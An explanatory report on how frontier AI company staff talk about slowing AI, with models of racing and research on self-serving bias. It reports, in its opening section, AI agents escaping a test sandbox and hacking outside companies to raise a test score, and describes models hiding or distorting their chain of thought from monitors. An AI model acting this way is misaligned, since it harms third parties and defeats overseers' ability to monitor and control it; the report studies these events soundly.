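# Self-trust, incentives and motivated reasoning in AI company employees' views on the pace of AI

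## What do people at frontier AI companies say about how fast AI should go?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). Pace means how fast AI capabilities advance, at one company or across the field. In 2026, many of the people who set that pace began to say publicly that it was too fast or soon might be, though their companies kept building AI.

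Some of these people seem to think that their own employer is careful enough to press ahead while its rivals should slow down, a view this report calls the own-company exception. It could be a sound judgment by people who know their colleagues' work at first hand, but it could also be a comfortable belief for people whose pay depends on the company's success. Part of that pay is usually equity, meaning shares in the employer or rights to shares. It vests, or becomes theirs, in stages, so anyone who leaves early normally gives up the rest.

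Pace became an urgent question in 2026 because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. As long as people write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results, their working speed limits progress. Once models do much of that work, each generation can help build the next one sooner, which leaves less time to check each model. In June, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI described its research in similar terms in September. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, and that several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because AI agents (models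 that carry out tasks on their own) handled much of it. People still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on which safeguards or pauses apply at each level of capability, has a top tier called "critical". The company has promised to stop development at that tier until its controls improve. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached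 that tier. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

### The letter of July 2026

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July, a week after that disclosure. Mowshowitz prints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers write that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that capabilities then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may therefore need a way to buy time, but competition discourages each company and each country from slowing alone, and the tools for slowing everyone at once do not exist. So they ask the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

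The launch-day list, copied in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Of the 1,134, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz put the total at 1,224 a day later, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put it at 1,324 by 2 August. The many senior signers include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of his co-founders; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz singled out xAI as conspicuously absent.

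Support looks thinner as a share of staff, and it varies widely by company. Mowshowitz reprints a calculation by Andrew Trask that puts signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The headcounts come from LinkedIn, and the DeepMind figure is if anything too high, because the Google signers include people outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. The roughly 90% of Anthropic employees who did not sign may have disagreed, or may never have got round to it. Employees who signed at OpenAI and Anthropic were on the same side as management, since both companies endorsed the letter. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters his company had helped to shape the letter's language.

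The letter does not ask any company to slow down now. It proposes no speed limit and no capability level at which one should begin. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", but some do want something close to one. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, one signer, David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, says he is "quite afraid" of every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Another signer, Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, describes deliberate pacing as "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that may never be necessary.

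Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, complained that the letter understates the danger with phrases such as "may need". Mowshowitz, who quotes him, would also have preferred stronger wording, but thinks the mild wording made so many signatures possible. That seems right, but the mild wording also means that a signature shows only that someone wants the field to have the option of slowing, not whether they would have their own company slow first, last or at all.

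### Pachocki, Amodei and Altman

In September, individual leaders went further than the letter. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published on 6 September, that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment here means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards, and scaling means training with ever more computing power.

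Pachocki's reasons are technical. Developers can reward a model for behaving well, which works on average, but the model may still go wrong in situations its training did not cover. They can also steer it towards the well-behaved part of the text it learned from, but enough later training on very hard objectives can teach it to distort its well-meaning reasoning to fit the objective. OpenAI's main safeguard against both failures is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but he reports that this safeguard is becoming less dependable. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

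Pachocki's "no lab" includes OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, so the company's critics can use the sentence against it. But the essay is less of a call to stop than that sentence suggests. "For much longer" permits full speed for a while yet. Pachocki sees the need for defences against other AI as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. He also says that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because the company believes "it is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He adds that he does not think greatly accelerating the research is the right thing for the field to do collectively, and that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist.

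Six days later, Amodei (2026) published his own call, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He was persuaded by AI's drastically faster progress since about the summer, which came mainly from AI helping to build AI, and by the Hugging Face attack, which showed what a swarm of misaligned agents would attempt. He conceded that Anthropic had had similar, milder incidents, and said every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it.

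Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access; companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress; and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders verify a slowdown but does not itself slow development. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable" but repeats that the industry must slow down enough to steer safely. Amodei wants this slowdown to be mostly shared.

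Altman's statements are more scattered. In July he told reporters about the "need to pace it as the models get more capable", according to Axios. By September he was more specific, telling Fortune that OpenAI was not in a position to "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on alignment and monitoring, and that a 10% chance of catastrophe was not acceptable. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) also cites a Bloomberg report from the same week that Altman had told staff OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work, possibly together with other companies, though he could not say whether they would all agree.

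Altman and Musk both publicly agreed with Amodei's essay when it appeared, with Musk writing "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, pointed out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Altman accepted that the turn towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He also said that OpenAI need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). But a company can do a great deal of safety work without slowing down, so this remark does not commit OpenAI to slowing down alone.

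### Who should slow down?

People who agree that AI should slow down can disagree about who should do it. The easiest position to hold is that everyone should slow down together. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, wrote, "There is nothing to lose from collectively slowing down." Leo Gao of OpenAI said, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

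Others would slow down only if everyone else did. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, applied the condition to countries, and wanted the United States to "avoid slowing development while competitors continue to advance". Axios noted that this is a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies would be safer if they slowed together than if none did, but each gains ground by carrying on, whatever the others do, so without an enforceable deal they all carry on. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the government's version of the argument in September, when he said the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

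A company can also slow down alone, and Pachocki promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". The phrase "as needed" leaves OpenAI to decide when that is necessary. Companies have slowed down on their own, but only briefly so far. Altman said the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Berkowitz recalled that OpenAI announced in August that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity worries. OpenAI released Astra in early September. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

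The remaining position is the own-company exception, that one's own company should continue while the others slow. It does not appear in any of the 70 public comments on the letter, though a chief executive would find it awkward to say publicly. The argument that people hold it is based mostly on conduct, such as OpenAI's decision to pursue recursive self-improvement while its chief scientist calls for restraint, and Anthropic's wish to lead. Amodei writes that Anthropic can pull its rivals towards safer practices more strongly when it is ahead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

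Critics think this amounts to the exception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Amodei admits to racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in order to set an example of safety on the way. "Admits" is too strong, because Amodei expressly denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind, and concedes only a side effect. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, more bluntly took the September essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. OpenAI has faced a similar charge. Axios reported that the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits while its leaders were asking for restraint across the field.

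Conduct is a poor guide here, though, because until an agreement exists, a company that would slow if its rivals did behaves exactly like one that never intends to slow. The two behave differently only towards rules that would bind them. On that test Amodei does fairly well. Lotz reports that the legislation he outlined in November includes speed limits against full recursive self-improvement, and frontier legislation of that kind would apply to Anthropic along with everyone else. His position is openly lopsided only towards other countries, and people in this industry will defend that kind of exception in print. Amodei wants both safety talks with China and continued export controls, and Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, has called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to adversarial nations.

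How common the own-company exception is among employees can therefore only be inferred from their statements and behaviour. The letter put the same request to everyone and recorded only those who agreed. A survey could measure this directly by having employees at each company rate the carefulness of their own employer and its rivals on the same scale, and then say who should slow first. Public remarks provide only partial evidence, and they conflict. Swante Scholz of Google, in a comment that akrolsmir copied, wrote "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon, who had accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. "I believe Anthropic is trying its best," Hubinger wrote in a post that Axios quoted, and in the same sentence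 he said that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

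## When would it be reasonable to speed up your own company and slow its rivals?

The own-company exception can look like plain self-regard, but a person with no stake in any company could hold it too. Imagine someone who cares only about lowering the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and who believes five things:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whatever any one company does.
2. The care taken by the leading company makes a real difference to how things turn out.
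3. One company (call it ours) is more careful than its rivals.
4. If our company speeds up, it becomes more likely to lead.
5. The benefit of that outweighs the harm of making the whole race faster.

This person should want our company to go faster and its rivals to go slower, for reasons unrelated to pay or loyalty. The first four beliefs are not enough without the fifth, which is about quantities.

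### The condition

Suppose that the outcome depends on which company leads when AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is then an average of the companies' risks, weighted by each one's chance of leading. When our company speeds up, it shifts some of that weight from the rival to itself, which helps if it is the safer of the two. It also makes everyone hurry, which adds risk whoever wins. So speeding up makes sense only if

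(rise in the chance of leading) × (rival's risk − own risk) > risk added to everyone

Suppose, using invented numbers, that our company would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it led, and the rival would have a 20% chance. Our company has a 40% chance of leading, so the total risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20%, or 16%. Speeding up raises its chance of leading to 60%, which alone would lower the total risk to 14%. But the faster race adds 3 percentage points, so speeding up raises the total risk from 16% to 17%, even though the safer company is now more likely to lead.

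Now suppose our company believes the rival's risk is 30%. The total risk starts at 22%, and speeding up brings it to 18% plus the same 3 points, or 21%, so speeding up now looks right. With these numbers, a 20-point rise in our company's chance of leading outweighs the 3 points of added risk only if the rival's risk is above 25%, more than 15 points higher than ours. Our company therefore has to be a good deal safer than its rival to justify speeding up.

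A ten-point error about the rival is enough to flip the decision, and that is a small error for a quantity like this one. No company has yet led at the stage that matters, so there is no track record to estimate from. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a real disagreement of about this size, over the chance that aligning a superintelligence would require a pause of ten years or more. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic agreed that 15% would be a crux, meaning that the wider argument depended on it, but put the chance nearer 5%. The post acknowledges that at 5% it would be hard to know how to weigh this danger against catastrophic misuse. It raises the suspicion that Anthropic's employees have biased reasons for their low numbers, but also reports that a decisive case against them has been harder to make than expected.

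### Will somebody else build it anyway?

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains why he was leaving a charitable funder to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and he does not think its medical and economic benefits justify that risk at present. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. He notes that people also misuse this argument when they really want to be part of the action.

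Anyone who says "anyway" is assuming that rivals will do the same thing whatever our company does. Carlsmith's later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* shows how much depends on this assumption, using an example of two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if his own country builds it first and 60% if the other does. If his country expects the other to rush, it should therefore rush too, since it gets a lower risk and a world order it prefers. But suppose the risk falls to 10% when neither rushes. If his country rushes while the other holds back, it adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and it would need a very strong preference for its own victory to accept that.

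Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Unlike the players in the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described, each side wants to rush only if the other does, so the outcome depends on what each expects. In a stag hunt, a company that announces its rivals will never slow down can help make this true. Carlsmith does not claim that the real race is a stag hunt. Some developers may not believe in the danger at all and would rush whatever anyone else did.

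The assumption also seems weaker for some rivals than for others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, so one national law could slow all of them together. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation of this kind, but thinks the problem is harder between countries, where no government has authority over everyone involved. "Someone will build it anyway" is therefore a better reason for an American company to worry about China than to try to outrun another American company.

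Even so, a company that stopped alone might achieve very little. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, discussed this in an interview that a reader quotes beneath Carlsmith's post. Speaking for himself, he said he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the AI might be dangerous but nobody could tell, he would ask what a pause could accomplish. It could be worth a great deal if other companies or governments would take the announcement seriously, but much less if they would laugh and carry on. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

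In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), is not sure what a company should do if it really cannot stop the race and is safer than the others. But he argues that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence for that reason takes on a greater responsibility to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". This is a fair demand, because the inequality compares speeding up with holding still while everyone else carries on, and it can favour speeding up even when a shared slowdown would be far better than either. A company that relies on it should therefore work hard to get a shared slowdown, and should accept one when it is on offer.

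### How much does the leader's care change the outcome?

Much of Amodei's case depends on the idea that developers can reduce the risk from AI by being careful. In his November essay, he rejects the view that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that whether people can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and that whether its developers lose control of it depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and calls the view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment.

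Their underlying disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. In terms of the inequality, care produces a large gap in risk between companies only when the problem is moderately hard. If alignment is easy, the careless company will probably manage it too. If it is far beyond anyone's present methods, the careful company might face a risk of 80% and the careless one 85%, and a five-point difference is a weak reason to speed up the race.

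The inequality also overstates the value of leading, because it treats the race as over once somebody has won. If our company builds a dangerous level of AI safely in March and the rival builds it carelessly in April, the world still faces the rival's risk. Leading helps only if our company uses its lead to make the later systems safer or to prevent them. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), the most detailed recent critique, takes Anthropic's plan to be something like this. On CA23's reading, the company will race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause there to use its lead for alignment research, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that makes the world safe from everyone else's AI. CA23 infers this plan from the company's behaviour, and Anthropic has not described its strategy in these terms.

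Spending a lead in this way, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", is attractive because a cautious company can do it without anyone's permission. But it gains only as much time as the lead is long, and CA23 predicts that Anthropic's will be less than a month. If so, the whole benefit of racing would be a few weeks of extra safety work, done under great pressure, and anyone who thinks the problem might take years to solve should not expect much from it. CA23 does, however, list as an advantage that the strategy is one of very few fully laid-out plans for reaching lasting safety.

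### Does the careful company have to be ahead?

Amodei's other argument for staying near the front is that Anthropic pulls its rivals towards safer practices, which it can do without winning. He calls this the "race to the top", and the pressure on rivals comes through customers, recruits and regulators. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed to him inconsistent with its warnings, including $500 billion in computing deals and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz reprints Amodei's reply, which answered with a list of commercially costly safety decisions and defended the underlying strategy. Amodei wrote that a company can set off a race to the top far more effectively when it is itself "at the frontier". He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the items on Calvin's list better, including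 the remark about second place.

This argument has some merit, because rivals have little reason to copy the practices of a company whose models nobody uses, and research on weak models may not carry over to strong ones. Even CA23 thinks that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. But Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at several companies do not prove that Anthropic led the others to adopt them, since all of them faced the same pressure from regulators.

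Even if the race to the top works as Amodei says, it only gives a company a reason to be at the frontier, and a company can be there in second or third place. It also partly weakens the case for winning, because if rivals copy Anthropic's precautions, the risk they pose falls towards Anthropic's own and it matters less which company leads. The more a company believes its example is improving its rivals, the less reason it has to believe they are so dangerous that it must beat them.

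It is also unclear how much speeding up improves a company's chance of leading, because its rivals can speed up too. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes three years in which OpenAI led almost unchallenged, followed by a winter in which most insiders thought Anthropic had pulled ahead where it mattered. It then calls the contest between the two companies "too close to call".

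The harm from a faster race is just as hard to measure. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, a 2023 post based on conversations with the company's staff and others, relays one argument that the harm is small, which is that OpenAI already intended to go as fast as it could. On this argument, a new competitor would give OpenAI no further reason to hurry, and might even draw away some of its investors and customers. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that Anthropic now speeds up the race "at least a little", because even a company that cares nothing about extinction has ordinary reasons to delay a release, such as bugs and security holes, and a serious competitor makes it more willing to release anyway. The post also holds that Anthropic's founding probably shortened the time to powerful AI significantly.

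On balance, Carlsmith sides with Anthropic, though less confidently than one might expect from someone about to work there. He thinks AI companies are unusually well placed to do useful things such as studying frontier models for dangerous behaviour, publishing what they find and supporting sensible regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but adds that the comparison is fair only if one also imagines what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of any case for the company that relies on its doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. That doubt matters a great deal for the inequality, because a leader that will not give up revenue to be careful is not much safer than its rival when the two conflict.

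All these reasons concern whether Anthropic should exist and whether a safety researcher should join it, but they do not show that it should go faster than it already does. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and a co-author, addresses the case for racing directly, mainly as it applies to powerful nations. It argues that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives.

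### When each company thinks it is the safer one

Now suppose two companies are each deciding whether to speed up, and each believes that its own risk is 10%. They start with even chances of leading. A company that speeds up alone raises its chance of leading by 20 points, and each company that speeds up adds 3 points to everyone's risk. If both speed up, their chances stay even and the added risk is 6 points. The table shows the total risk as one of the companies would calculate it, depending on what it believes about the other.

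| | If it puts the rival's risk at 20% | If it puts the rival's risk at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 15% | 20% |
| Only our company speeds up | 16% | 19% |
| Only the rival speeds up | 20% | 27% |
| Both speed up | 21% | 26% |

A company that puts its rival's risk at 30% should speed up whether or not the rival does. Speeding up lowers the overall risk from 20% to 19% if the rival holds back, and from 27% to 26% if the rival speeds up. If both companies think this way, both speed up, and each faces a 26% risk by its own estimate, when it could have had 20% if both had held back. Their low opinion of each other has put them in a true prisoner's dilemma. A company that puts its rival's risk at 20% should hold back even if the rival is already racing.

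Each company could be right about its own risk, even though they cannot both be right about which of them is safer. If each really carries a 10% risk, the true risk was 10% to begin with, and their race has raised it to 16% without changing which company is likely to win.

Each company would also like the other to slow down. In the example at the start, if the rival slowed enough to raise our company's chance of leading from 40% to 60%, the total risk would fall from 16% to 14%, without the added risk of a faster race. But the rival can make the same calculation about us, so neither will agree to slow down alone, and only a shared slowdown is worth proposing.

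Companies may race even if they don't think they are safer than their rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, when the industry's resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

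The model also has a critical number of firms. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer firms than this, but when there are more, it races even though it expects to lose by achieving AGI. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the university's policy school, that the other firms are racing and a catastrophe caused by one of them would also hurt a firm that stayed out, so that firm may as well race and hope to win. This would explain how a chief executive can sincerely call for the whole industry to slow down while spending billions on going faster. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

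The inequality treats the 3 points of added risk as fixed, but in the model rivals react to what a firm does. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, the others should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. So a careful company may gain more by credibly slowing down than by winning. The difficulty is making the commitment credible. Calvin's list, as Mowshowitz summarises it, includes Anthropic's decision to drop its safety framework's commitments to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, but in the model rivals slow down because the firm cannot change its mind.

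This model is theoretical, and nobody has tested it on real AI companies. It also doesn't support limiting computing power and other resources in every case. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but that it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are only a few firms, extra resources can allow them to do safety work while they race.

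### Private information

Employees at two rival companies can each believe their own company is safer without being biased. Suppose a sensible outsider would put the risk from any frontier company at 30%. An engineer at one company has watched her colleagues find a dangerous flaw, delay a launch over it and argue honestly about the test results, so she lowers her estimate for her own company to 10%. She has seen nothing like this at the rival, whose internal arguments are secret, so she leaves its risk at 30%. An engineer at the rival has had the same experience at his own company and reaches the opposite conclusion. Both have responded sensibly to what they saw, and their combined views put them in the right-hand column of the table.

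The evidence they rely on is real but difficult for outsiders to check. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* reports that staff interviewed in 2023 said people at the company could voice doubts about a release or a publication, and that colleagues took those doubts seriously. It tentatively reports that staff objections had sometimes delayed a decision, but does not establish whether they changed it or only postponed it. A reader replied that plenty of organisations say they have a safety culture, but that these often work differently in practice. An employee who took part in the discussions would know more about such a delay than an outsider, but would not learn from it what happens in similar meetings at OpenAI.

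She can correct for some of this without any access to the rival. If her own company does careful work that outsiders never hear about, other companies probably do some too, and the people best placed to know say they do. She doesn't have to trust them completely, because in the example the case for speeding up fails once she lowers her estimate for the rival from 30% to below 25%. Private information is therefore a good explanation of why two groups of employees start out with opposite views, but a weaker one of why they would keep those views after learning what the other group thinks.

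Some evidence for ranking the companies by safety also comes from outside them. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed but calls its models obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways. Carlsmith, who had accepted a job at Anthropic but not yet started, wrote that he felt more comfortable joining it than he would have felt joining some of its competitors. Such judgments support the claim that Anthropic is safer, but the decision to speed up also requires an estimate of how much safer, which they don't provide.

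Inside knowledge can also give employees reason to distrust their own company, since they see its failures as well as its precautions. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. Some of the debate inside the two companies is about whether to train new ones at all. An employee who has watched an unreleased model misbehave, but has seen only the polished public versions of a rival's models, could reasonably conclude that her own company is more dangerous.

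## How does self-interest distort judgment without people noticing?

A company that overestimates the risk from a rival by ten percentage points may speed up when it should hold back, and honest people often make mistakes of that size. If these mistakes were random, about as many employees would underestimate the risk as overestimate it, and the errors would roughly cancel out across the company. But motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, pushes everyone who shares a wish towards the same mistake. When people wish for something that benefits themselves, the result is a self-serving bias, a tendency to judge what is fair, true or safe in one's own favour.

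Self-interest can have a small effect on judgment that still matters. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an earlier experiment on fair pay. Participants heard that one person had worked seven hours for $25, and then said what someone who had worked ten hours should get. They thought $35.24 was fair when they had worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 when somebody else had. Neither answer looks greedy, so a person who gave the higher one would have no reason to suspect that self-interest had influenced it.

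### From a wish to a belief

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the explanation that most later work starts from. After reviewing several decades of experiments, Kunda concluded that people cannot simply believe what they like. Because they want to feel reasonable, they accept a welcome conclusion only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, but their wish to reach that conclusion affects how they build the case.

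Suppose an engineer wants to believe that her company's new model is safe enough to release. She remembers the tests it passed more readily than the odd behaviour a colleague mentioned in the spring. She accepts reassuring results after reading the summary, but when a result is worrying she asks how many trials it used and whether the set-up was realistic, and she finds a flaw because no test is perfect. She ends up with a list of real reasons that she could defend in a meeting, and she sincerely believes the conclusion. She never sees the list she would have made if she had wanted to delay the release. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity".

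Experimental evidence supports the separate steps. Kunda and two colleagues led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was, then asked them for memories relevant to their own personality. The first group recalled more introverted episodes, and recalled them faster. In a related experiment, wanting to have a trait shifted people's opinion of themselves, but extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait the experimenters had praised.

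In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied people's lower standard of proof for good news. Participants used a paper strip to test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency that the experimenters had made up. The strip never changed colour. Some participants believed this meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those with the bad news took longer to accept the result, and more of them repeated the test. Repeating a test is good practice, but someone who double-checks only bad news will end up with too much good news. So would a company that reran only the safety tests its models failed, even if it ran each test properly.

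Someone engaged in motivated reasoning believes what she says, but would have believed something else if her interests had been different. This distinguishes her from a liar, who knows the truth and says something else. Motivated reasoning also differs from simply responding to an incentive, since an employee who thinks her company is reckless but stays because the job pays well may judge the danger accurately. An honest error is different again, because the person would have made it whichever answer suited her.

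All four people might tell a journalist that their company is careful, so we can't tell them apart by their public statements. An experimenter can pay people for accurate answers that nobody else will see, which gives liars a reason to say what they believe. If she also decides at random who has an interest in which answer, honest errors should favour each side equally.

### Two sides of one lawsuit

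The best-known experiments of this kind simulate a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Two participants play the plaintiff and the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knows the other has read them. Each predicts what a real judge awarded on that evidence, with a small reward for coming close. They then have 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and legal fees mount every five minutes until they do. In the early versions, plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as defendants', and the pairs whose predictions differed most were the least likely to settle.

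That pattern left open whether the bias caused the failed negotiations or merely accompanied them. To test this, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, told some participants which side they were on before they read the case. Others read the case and made their predictions first, then learned their side just before negotiating. This second group's predictions were closer together, and they settled more often. Autor (2006), in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, points out that the order no longer seems to matter once the analysis accounts for the difference in perceptions. He says the second group's predictions were likely closer because it is easier to read new evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate one has already made.

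Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role from the start. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses account for the data, shifted most of the weight to there being no effect. They still count the replication as a success, partly because the way people weighed the legal arguments fully explained the drop in settlements. That verdict seems generous. The direction of the 1995 result looks believable, but its size is unreliable.

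Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff later used the same lawsuit to test a remedy on 49 pairs of business students. In pairs given no help, plaintiffs predicted an award that was on average $21,783 higher than defendants predicted, a large gap given that the judge had actually awarded $30,560, and 35% of these pairs failed to settle. In the other pairs, students first had to write down the weaknesses in their own case. Their average gap was $4,676, and only 4% failed to settle. The students could evidently see the weaknesses, but most did not take them into account until they had to write them down.

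The bias also appears in disputes about law instead of facts, and it appears quickly. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued an insider-trading case in groups of three, randomly assigned as the government's lawyer, the defendant's lawyer and the judge. Afterwards they predicted anonymously who would win in the Supreme Court. More than 50% of the government's lawyers predicted a government win, against fewer than 20% of the defendant's lawyers, with the judges in between. Most of these students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. Reminding some of them that they were now answering as "a neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect.

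### Professionals, and people paid to be accurate

Self-interest can also bias professionals, who have more experience than students playing lawyers. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors from one of the Big Four firms. Half read that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Years of experience made no difference. When the auditors gave their own figures for the items, those working for the company again favored it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

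An effect of eight percentage points is modest, but the circumstances made an effect harder to find. The scenario was imaginary, and nobody had to justify an answer to a client. The auditors also had particular reason to be on guard against favouring a client, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

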